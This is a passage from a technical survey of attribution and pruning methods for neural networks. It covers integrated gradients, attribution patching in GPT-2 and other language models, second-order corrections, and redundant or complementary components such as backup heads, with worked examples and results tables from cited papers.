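A more general answer to saturation is to measure the slope at several points on the way to the replacement value. Sundararajan and colleagues developed this idea, called integrated gradients, to measure how much each input, such as a pixel, contributes to a prediction F. They draw a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The score of input i is

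(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

which is the change in that input multiplied by its average slope along the line.

For the sigmoid at an input of 8, one can approximate the average with five evenly spaced points.

| Input | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2139 |
| 2.4 | 0.0763 |
| 4.0 | 0.0177 |
| 5.6 | 0.0037 |
| 7.2 | 0.0007 |

The average slope is 0.0624, and multiplying it by 8 gives 0.50, the true change. Averaging the slope also gives the correct change for the loss (w − 1)². The slope averages −1 between w = 0 and w = 1, so moving w from 1 to 0 raises the loss by 1.

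With enough points, the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. They needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations for each prediction.

Completeness guarantees only the total of the scores, so integrated gradients can still give a score of zero to something whose removal has a large effect. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Yet setting x₂ alone to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

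Moving x₂ to zero along its own path, with x₁ held at 1, would give the correct answer. But a separate path for every component would take more computation than ablation, which needs only one run per component. Integrated gradients saves time only when all the components share a path.

Hanna and colleagues used a shared path to find circuits in GPT-2 small, scoring its 32,491 edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Their method blends the two prompts' input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words) in varying proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the slopes. Five blends were enough. Blending also moves the model away from the point where KL divergence has zero slope, which makes that measure usable. The resulting circuits were at least as faithful to the model's behaviour as those from plain attribution patching, although exact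 patching sometimes produced better ones. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes this method as a way to deal with a locally flat loss.

Even on a straight path, some steps can fall where the slope is close to zero and add little to the score. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found this in the first and last fifths of the path for one connection in GPT-2's name task. Flat stretches don't affect the accuracy of an exact integral, but when it is approximated with only five steps, several can fall on them. They instead choose each step by following the gradient that brings the model's output closer to its output with the replacement activation. This made circuits up to 17.7% more faithful on the tasks they tested. However, they multiply the average slope by the overall change in activation, as if the path were still straight. On a curved path, completeness no longer guarantees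 that the scores add up to the change in loss.

### SInGE: integrating while shrinking the weights

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, apply the idea to pruning. They chose neurons at random in ResNet-56, an image classifier with 852,000 weights, and gradually shrank each neuron's weights towards zero. For some neurons, the gradient was small at first but rose sharply as the weights shrank, so a score based on the starting gradient would have marked them as safe to remove.

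SInGE repeatedly multiplies a neuron's weights by a constant such as 0.95. At 0.95, the weights shrink to 1% of their original size in about 90 steps. At each step, SInGE multiplies the norm of the shrunken weights by the norm of the gradient, and it adds these products to get the score. Norms are never negative, so if the loss rises and then falls back, both movements add to the score. SInGE therefore measures how steep the whole path is, which can differ from the removal effect.

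Yvinec and colleagues pruned ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The intact network had an accuracy of 93.46%.

| Score | 75% of weights removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Gradient norm | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Magnitude × gradient norm | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| Gradient norm, summed over the path | 93.01% | 91.90% | 77.20% |
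| Magnitude × gradient norm, summed over the path (SInGE) | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

Retraining may account for part of integration's lead in the last column, where every other score reduced the network to chance accuracy. Yvinec and colleagues describe these results as being without fine-tuning, but the figures of 77.20% and 85.38% also appear in their separate test of fine-tuning. There they are the accuracies after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, done after pruning and during pruning, respectively. The results at 85% do not have this overlap. In those results, multiplying the gradient norm by the magnitude raised accuracy from 28.31% to 90.28%, and integrating the product along the path added another 2.5 percentage points.

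## How large the linear error is in language models, and how it is corrected

Researchers measure the error of linear estimates in language models by comparing the estimates for many components with the exact effects of patching those components. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to none, depending on the model and the kind of component.

### Poor estimates, good circuits

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored every connection between components by attribution patching and kept those with the largest absolute scores. They checked the resulting circuits against ones that other researchers had already worked out for three tasks. Two were the name and year tasks in GPT-2 small, and the third was completing a docstring (the description inside a Python function) with a small model whose four layers contain only attention. They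 mainly compared attribution patching with ACDC, an automated search that tests connections by exact patching and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching matched the known circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, with far less computation.

Syed and colleagues then compared the estimates with exact patching, but only on the docstring model, because patching every connection in GPT-2 small took too much computation. The estimates explained just 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

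The slope is weak evidence for this. When two sets of numbers have the same spread, the slope of the best-fitting line equals their correlation, which here is the square root of 0.27, or 0.52. Fitting the line the other way, to predict the estimates from the true effects, would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, which would suggest that the estimates are about half as large as the true effects.

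The outliers are better evidence of overestimation. For the most extreme ones, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its replacement. The model's performance changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. These outliers were all connections from the model's embeddings. Syed and colleagues suspect that the curve bends because a blend of two prompts' embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

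A few outliers can make estimated effects correlate poorly with true effects, but the estimates can still identify the right circuit, because this only requires the important connections to rank above the others. Suppose that 5 of 100 connections have a true effect of 1 and the rest have none. If the estimates are 10 for one of the five, 0.5 for the other four and 0 for the rest, R² is 0.27, as in the docstring model, but the five highest estimates still belong to the right five connections.

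The test was also fairly lenient, because it measured agreement with circuits that people had found, and Syed and colleagues call those circuits imperfect. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had kept gave better results than attribution patching alone. Syed and colleagues recommend running attribution patching first and then ACDC. This corrects overestimates but cannot restore a connection that attribution patching has already discarded.

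### Agreement in other models

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching on the name task in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. For the outputs of the neuron blocks in GPT-2 Large, the estimates from attribution patching had almost no correlation with the exact results (0.006).

Their alternative, RelP, also needs only one backward pass, but treats some quantities as constants so that their slopes cannot distort the estimate. These quantities include the attention weights, the factors by which normalisation layers rescale activations, and part of each neuron's activation function. RelP raised the correlation in GPT-2 Large to 0.956, though the improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

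The accuracy of the estimates can also differ widely between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It reports a correlation between estimated and true effects of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error of attribution patching from the curvature. Let M be the model's output score, such as the log-probability of the right word, and let a be a component's activation. Patching changes a by δ. The true effect is

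M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the slope of M with respect to a, and H is the Hessian of M with respect to a. Attribution patching keeps only g·δ, so its error is the quadratic term plus the remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the way, the remainder is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6. Halving the change in activation therefore cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the limit on the remainder to an eighth.

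Two backward passes are enough to compute the quadratic term without building the whole Hessian. The first gives g, whose dot product with δ is a single number. The second gives the gradient of that number with respect to a, which is the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Taking the dot product of Hδ with δ then gives δᵀHδ.

For example, suppose that M = a₁·a₂ and that patching changes both activations from 1 to 0. M really falls by 1.

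1. Both slopes are 1 and both changes are −1, so the first-order estimate is −2.
2. As a function of the activations, g·δ is −a₂ − a₁. Its slope with respect to each activation is −1, so Hδ = (−1, −1).
3. δᵀHδ is then 2. Adding half of it to the estimate gives −1, the true effect.

The same quantities give a warning score, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score, although a high value means that the estimate is unreliable:

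R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|g·δ|)

This ratio is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example it is 0.5, which matches the actual error of half the estimate. At 1 or above, the correction is large enough to cancel the estimate or reverse its sign.

For large changes, splitting the correction into K equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each divides the limit on the remainder by K². This helps greatly with saturation. When a sigmoid's input moves from 8 to 0, its output falls by 0.50. One correction step predicts a fall of only 0.013, while five steps predict 0.476. R is about 4 here, so the warning score would flag the estimate even though one step cannot correct it.

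### Errors before and after correction

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) with 124 million to 9 billion weights. They used the name task, the year task and factual questions such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The second prompt swapped the two names in the name task and replaced one word or word fragment with a random one in the other tasks.

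The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the last column, integrated gradients used a separate path for each head.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
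| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

Five steps removed more than 80% of the error on names in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. They also improved the ranking of heads on the year task in GPT-2, where the estimated top five included 83.2% of the true top five, up from 70.1%.

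In Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubled the error on names. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes in activation so large that the curvature at the starting point no longer describes the path. The same problem occurs with the function e^(−x). Moving x from 0 to 4 lowers the function by 0.98, but the first-order estimate is a fall of 4, and adding the quadratic term changes the estimate to a rise of 4. Splitting the move into five equal steps and using both terms at each step gives a fall of 0.86, close to the true value.

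The errors on factual questions are harder to explain by curvature. With enough steps, both the stepwise correction and integrated gradients should reach the exact effect of patching a head, but in Pythia-410M both left an error of about 64%. On names in the same model, integrated gradients had an error of 18.5% with 35 steps, no better than with ten. If curvature along the path caused the remaining error, more steps should have reduced it. Another possible cause is that the gradients describe a different change in activation from the one that exact patching makes.

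### Whether the error arises at the component or after it

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the network responds after the patched component, not from curvature at the component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the model's output score with respect to the neuron's input. The output score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%. If they are right, methods that adjust only the calculation at the component, as they say AtP\* does, can fix only a small part of the error.

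For attention heads this must be right, because they patched each head's output, and nothing remains to curve except the layers after it. For neurons, their test is unfair to local corrections. If z is the neuron's input and f its activation function, the curvature of M with respect to z is

f″(z)·M′ + f′(z)²·M″

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of M with respect to the neuron's output. The local correction they tested uses f″(z) alone. Without M′, it measures the change in the neuron's output, not in the model's score, and would give a large correction even to a neuron that nothing later depends on.

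Their measurements suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. This table gives the median error relative to the true effect for four kinds of component in Pythia-410M.

| What is patched | No correction | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron input | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron output | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| All activations passed on by a layer | 45.4% | 13.6% |

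Patching a neuron's input has the same effect as patching its output to match, since the input affects the network only through the output. Yet the error is about eight times larger for inputs. The samples of neurons differed in size, but the pattern is the same in Pythia-2.8B, where the error is 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs. This supports the simpler remedy that Kramár and colleagues recommended, scoring neurons by their outputs. The second-order correction adds almost nothing for neuron outputs.

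The direct comparison with AtP\* is also limited. In Pythia-410M, AtP\* cut the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction cut it to 1.0%. But Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they applied it to the outputs of heads, although its exact calculation of attention weights was designed for patching queries and keys.

### Head L4H11 in GPT-2

L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from 0) is an example of how an underestimate can affect a circuit. It belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name task. Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of all 144 heads on 50 prompts and compared the estimates with the results of exact patching.

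| | Effect of L4H11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| First-order estimate | 0.174 | 27 |
| After one correction step | 0.404 | 12 |

The first-order estimate for this head was 4.4 times too small. A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest estimates would have missed only this one from the true top 26. With the correction, the estimated top 15 and top 26 each contained exactly the right heads.

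The correction recovered only about 39% of the missing effect, and L4H11 still fell outside the estimated top ten. But its warning score was 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. A researcher who followed up the warning with an exact patch would have found the head's true effect.

Across all the heads, the correction hardly changed the agreement between the estimated and true rankings, which was 0.568 before and 0.567 after, where 1 is perfect. It helped by moving a few heads into or out of the circuit.

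### Flagging estimates before correcting them

Zhang and Wang propose a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix, which estimates every component's effect by attribution patching, flags the components with a high warning score and corrects only those estimates. On GPT-2's name task, with a threshold of 0.1, they report that this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every estimate, using 28% of the computation.

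However, the warning score contains δᵀHδ, the only quantity the one-step correction needs. Once you have calculated the score for every component, you can correct them all with no extra computation. Flagging components saves computation only if the scores come from a simpler calculation or if the correction requires more computation, for example because it takes several steps.

The score also raises many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested how well it found errors of more than 50% in 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it caught 89% of the estimates that were this wrong, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates did, so a flagged estimate was a little over twice as likely as average to be this wrong. This may be acceptable for a first filter, since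 a false alarm does little harm.

The amount of computation depends on whether one Hessian-vector product can be used for many components. Zhang and Wang describe calculating a single product for all components together, then multiplying each component's part of the result by its own δ. For component i, this gives the desired term δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ plus a cross term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every other component j. These cross terms do not belong in an estimate of the effect of patching component i alone.

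Computing the products separately avoids the cross terms, but each product requires a forward pass and two backward passes. Exact patching of a flagged component requires only one forward pass and leaves no error, so it is usually the most sensible fix.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

In the October 2026 follow-up *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang use exact patches to replace some estimates and to learn how wrong the others are likely to be. In their timings, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time.

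The Guided-AP method relies on the fact that errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. It divides a layer's neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patches a random sample from each group, 64 neurons in all. It adds the median error in this sample to every estimate that remains unchecked. It uses another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. Because a few errors are huge, the median is a better correction than the mean for most neurons. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.096.

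The table compares the methods on names in Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each. The error shown is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
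| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Guided-AP had the lowest error of the methods that did not patch every neuron. Across three tasks in Gemma, its average error was 17 to 26% lower than when the same time was spent on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, it was 11 to 24% lower.

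The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, shifting the remaining estimates by that median made them worse in eight of nine tests.

Guided-AP is less useful for finding components that attribution patching has missed. It adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, so an important neuron with a low estimate still ranks below the same unchecked neurons. In these experiments, exact patching of the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest true effects, so few were left to find.

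A second version of the method gives each component its own correction, learned from other prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated the average error for each attention head they measured, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual questions, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in one Qwen model and 79% in another, although they had measured only 13 to 18% of the heads. Where the correction helped, they calculated that it would save more computation than it required after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

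On names in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction made the error of the averages 52% larger. This is probably because the heads with the largest estimates were patched on each prompt, so many heads were measured only on prompts where their estimates were unusually large. A head's error on those prompts can differ from its usual error, even in sign.

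## Components that matter only in combination

The corrections in the previous section bring an estimate closer to the true effect of removing one component. But pruning removes many components together, and even if we know the exact effect of removing each one alone, we can be wrong about the effect of removing them all. Two tiny networks illustrate this, each with two components, a and b, both equal to 1, and an output y that should be 1.

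| Output | Cost of removing a | Cost of removing b | Sum | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y = a·b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With min(1, a + b), the components are redundant, because either one can produce the output alone. Both get a score of zero, so pruning every component with a score of zero removes both and destroys the output. With a·b, the components are complementary. Removing either one ruins the output and removing the other as well does no further harm, so the sum of their scores is twice the damage from removing both.

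### What the cross terms can detect

The interaction between the two components is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. It is +1 for min(1, a + b) and −1 for a·b. The cross term h₁₂·w₁·w₂ in the Taylor expansion is supposed to account for this interaction.

A second-order estimate that includes the cross term h₁₂ correctly predicts the effect of removing a and b together when the loss is 1 − a·b and both start at 1. Both slopes are −1, both curvatures are 0, and h₁₂ is −1. Setting a and b to zero gives a predicted increase in loss of 2 from the first-order terms, and the cross term reduces this to 1, which is the actual increase.

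For min(1, a + b), the cross term doesn't detect the interaction. At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, where the function is flat, so the slopes, the curvatures and the cross term are all zero. The output falls only once a + b drops below 1, and removing one component entirely brings the sum down to exactly 1. Even a method that uses the full Hessian, such as Optimal Brain Surgeon, would predict no harm from removing both.

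Ablating pairs would find such cases, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and its 32,491 edges form about 528 million. Larger groups are even more numerous.

Interactions also affect the measurement for a single component. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the result of patching one component depends partly on the state of the others. For example, in a·b, removing a lowers the product by 1 while b is present and has no effect once b is gone. They prove that this dependence grows with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and is negligible if the model is nearly linear between them. In GPT-2's name circuit, patching missed some components whose importance depends on other components, as in the first toy network, and exaggerated the importance of others, as in the second.

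### Redundant connections in GPT-2

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for redundant and complementary connections in GPT-2 small. They call redundant connections into the same component an OR gate, complementary ones an AND gate, and ones whose effects simply add up an ADDER gate.

To separate AND, OR and ADDER connections, they used two kinds of patching that Heimersheim and Nanda contrast. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run reveals AND connections but misses OR connections, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run does the reverse. Both kinds reveal ADDER connections.

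Chen and colleagues sorted the connections for the name task this way, then removed one or two at a time from the same receiving component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little, but this follows partly from how they defined OR connections, as ones that the removal test does not detect. The gates also fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles.

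Most circuit searches use only the removal test. A search that removes connections one by one keeps a single connection from each OR gate, because the last one becomes essential once the others are gone. The search order determines which one remains. Attribution patching scores each connection with the others still in place, so it finds none of the connections in an ideal OR gate.

This helps explain why repeated searches give different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds. One of the search methods learns which connections to keep. When it used only the removal test, two of its 1,000-connection circuits differed on average by about 90 more connections than when it used both tests.

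Deleting the circuits found with both tests hurt task performance more, which suggests they contained more of the redundant parts. But keeping only these circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour any better. A circuit needs just one connection from each OR gate to work, so testing whether the circuit is sufficient cannot show that the others are missing.

### Backup heads

Removing all three Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small at once lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 5%, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail at the name task without these heads.

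The eight Backup Name Movers made up for the loss. Before the removal, four had resembled weaker Name Movers, two had copied both names equally, one had mostly attended to and copied the first "John", and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Backups are easy to leave out of a circuit. The intact model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of it. A smaller circuit with no Backup or Negative Name Movers came within 0.1, so it looked better by this measure. To find such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The smaller circuit failed this test when they removed whole types of head, while the 26-head circuit passed. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the results differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09 even for the 26-head circuit,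 so other parts of the model must also be able to contribute.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found layers compensating for one another in language models trained without dropout. The effect also occurs outside the name task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models on ordinary text, even when only one head was removed, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

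### Backups that were already active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many "backup" components work the same way before and after the main component is removed, although the name suggests that they switch on when it fails. They call these components counterweights because, in the intact model, they oppose the main component, and removing it takes away what they were opposing.

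Suppose a main head adds m = 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head always adds 2 − m, which here is −1. The total is 2.

| Removed | Main head adds | Later head adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Main head | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Later head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the main head leaves the total unchanged, and removing only the later head raises it by 1. If these effects were additive, removing both heads would raise the total by 1, but it lowers the total by 2. The later head applies the same rule throughout. Because everything in this example is linear, the first-order score is exact for each head, yet the two scores do not sum to the effect of removing both.

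Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on the matching false one, and measured how much other parts of the model contributed at each step. The contribution of a component that switches on would stay at its usual level and then rise, while that of a counterweight would change in a straight line from the start.

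Of 81 neurons and other directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights while the other 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the two steps in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The method could test ten heads in GPT-2's name circuit. Seven of them fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

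The in-between steps are a fairly weak test, since many smooth curves would also pass near them. Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 directions linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the sample is not representative. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads also did not fit. If the account is right for the others, their compensation is easier to predict than compensation in the flat function min(1, a + b), because the intact network already contains the slopes that produce it.

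The account also implies that the amount of compensation depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to 4 for both removes the difference between them. Setting it to zero moves it well below even the false statement's value, so any counterweight responds much more strongly.

### Heads that seemed dispensable

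*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports the interaction among attention heads that a gradient score ranks highly. Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four blocks of neurons, to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. For each component, Ye compared the gradient norm of its weights with the drop in accuracy when its output was set to its mean.

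The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 on reversing and 0.27 on sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten training runs. Using zeros instead of means gave similar averages, 0.73 on reversing and 0.34 on sorting.

Ye called a component overrated if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient norm than by removal effect, and underrated if it ranked at least six places lower. On sorting, the overrated heads were mostly in the early layers and the underrated ones in the last layer. Removing overrated components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, and in two of the ten runs the model got no answers correct.

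Removing the components together did 14 times as much damage as removing one did on average. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but the prediction should be the sum of the damage from each removal. Ye does not say how many components were removed together. The ten runs contained 35 overrated heads, or 3.5 per run, so if the test removed all of them, the individual damage would add up to about 11 points and the joint damage would be about four times as large. The runs also varied widely. In one, removing a single component did 9 points of damage on average, and removing them together did only 14, less than the 18 expected from two components if their effects added up.

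The gap could also arise without redundancy. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Removing one head might make the model slightly less certain of every number without changing any of them, and removing several might change many, even if the heads' effects on the logits just added up.

A separate test removed the two most extreme components of each type.

| Task | Accuracy lost without two underrated components | Accuracy lost without two overrated components |
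|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 36.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Sorting | 13.9 points | 25.4 points |

On sorting, where gradient norm seemed to fail, removing a pair of overrated components had a larger effect than removing a pair of underrated ones. The high gradient norms may therefore have predicted the effect of removing the pair better than the single ablations did. Ye also did not test the first-order Taylor score, which rescaling does not affect. The gradient norm on sorting was about three times larger in the second layer than in the last, so some of the mismatch might disappear with the Taylor score.

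### Why first-order scores can delete a whole layer

The signal must pass through every layer, but it can pass through any of the weights within a layer, so those weights are partly redundant. Pruning weights by their individual scores can therefore cause layer collapse, in which one layer loses all its weights while the others keep plenty.

Tanaka and colleagues explain this with their rule that g·w has the same total on both sides of a ReLU neuron, which takes only a few lines to derive. Take a neuron without a bias. Its inputs are xₖ, its incoming weights are wₖ, its sum is z and its activation is a. The slope of the loss with respect to z is s, so the gradient for each incoming weight is s·xₖ. Adding up g·w over these weights gives

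Σ s·xₖ·wₖ = s·z

Each outgoing weight vᵢ leads to a neuron whose sum has slope sᵢ, so its gradient is sᵢ·a. Adding up g·w over these weights gives

Σ sᵢ·a·vᵢ = a·Σ sᵢ·vᵢ = a·t

where t is the slope of the loss with respect to a. If z is positive, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, so a = z and t = s, and the two totals are equal. If z is negative, a and s are both zero, and so are both totals.

Across all the neurons between two layers of weights, the total score of the weights leading in equals the total score of the weights leading out. Every layer therefore has the same total score, so the average score is lowest in the layer with the most weights.

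Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 through two weights of 0.5 each and passes its activation on through ten weights of 0.1 each, whose contributions add up to an output of 1. Each incoming weight has a score of 0.5 and each outgoing weight a score of 0.1, which is exactly how much the output falls if that weight alone is removed. But removing the ten lowest-scoring weights removes every outgoing weight, and the output is zero. Removing one incoming and nine outgoing weights instead would leave an output of 0.05 and a network that can still learn. Recomputing the scores after every deletion leads to this better choice, because the incoming weights' scores fall as outgoing weights are removed.

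The proof covers sums in which positive and negative scores can cancel, whereas pruning usually ranks weights by |g·w|. Biases add further terms. The rule does not hold with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sum to a standard size. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron does not change the network's output, so their g·w values must add up to zero. The pattern can still hold where the proof does not apply. Tanaka and colleagues found that the average |g·w| was roughly inversely proportional to layer size in VGG-19, an image classifier, both with and without batch normalisation.

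They pruned networks before training, when the problem is most severe. Their method, SynFlow, scores each weight by its path-magnitude and recomputes the scores over 100 rounds of pruning. They prove that if a method's scores are positive and add up to the same total in every layer, it never empties a layer unnecessarily, as long as each round removes weights whose scores add up to less than that total. In tests on 12 combinations of networks and image datasets, SynFlow was consistently the most accurate method when fewer than about 1 in 32 weights remained. With lighter pruning, gradient-based methods sometimes did better.

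### Synergy between features

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) add interactions to a first-order score. They work with cross-layer transcoders, which reproduce a language model's calculation using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. One feature might respond to words beginning with "J". A feature can also write directly to several later layers. Interpreting each feature takes computation, so they want to keep as few features as possible.

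They first score the features by attribution patching. Then they take the features near the cut-off and test each one in combination with eight of the features already selected. For features b and c, the synergy is

M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the model's performance comes back when those features are restored. Because this formula measures recovery instead of damage, its sign is the opposite of the interaction in the toy networks. Complementary features have positive synergy, since neither helps without the other, and redundant ones have negative synergy.

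One feature in Llama-3.2-1B that responds to an initial "J" fell just below the cut-off. It had a synergy of +0.156 with a later feature for given names, apparently because the initial letter helps the model recognise a name such as "Jacob". Its synergy with a feature specific to "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests that the two carry overlapping information. The method counts only positive synergy, so the "J" feature's score rose above the cut-off. This suits a search for a small circuit that works, but it does not raise a feature's score for being a backup.

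The table shows the KL divergence between Llama-3.2-1B's original predictions on the name task and its predictions when only the selected features remained (lower is better).

| Selection method | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Attribution patching | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

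With 50 features, synergy did as well as plain attribution patching did with 75, but it made almost no difference with 100 or more. In Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the divergence with 50 features from 0.91 to 0.82, though exact patching reached 0.81.

Exact patching did poorly with 200 features, choosing a worse group than attribution patching, which is meant only to approximate it. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a single feature often had no effect because other features compensated for it. On average, only about 255 features in the Llama model and 185 in the Gemma model had any measurable effect, so exact patching had almost no basis for ranking the rest. Attribution patching could still rank them.

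### Shapley values for layers

A more systematic approach is to average a component's effect over many different contexts. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average amount a component improves the result when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time.

In both toy networks, the Shapley value of each component is 0.5. With min(1, a + b), whichever component is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. With a·b, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. The values correctly add up to 1, and neither component in the redundant pair scores 0 any more. But the two networks get identical scores, even though removing one component leaves the output unchanged in the first network and reduces it to 0 in the second. One number per component cannot capture this difference, even when it is averaged over every context.

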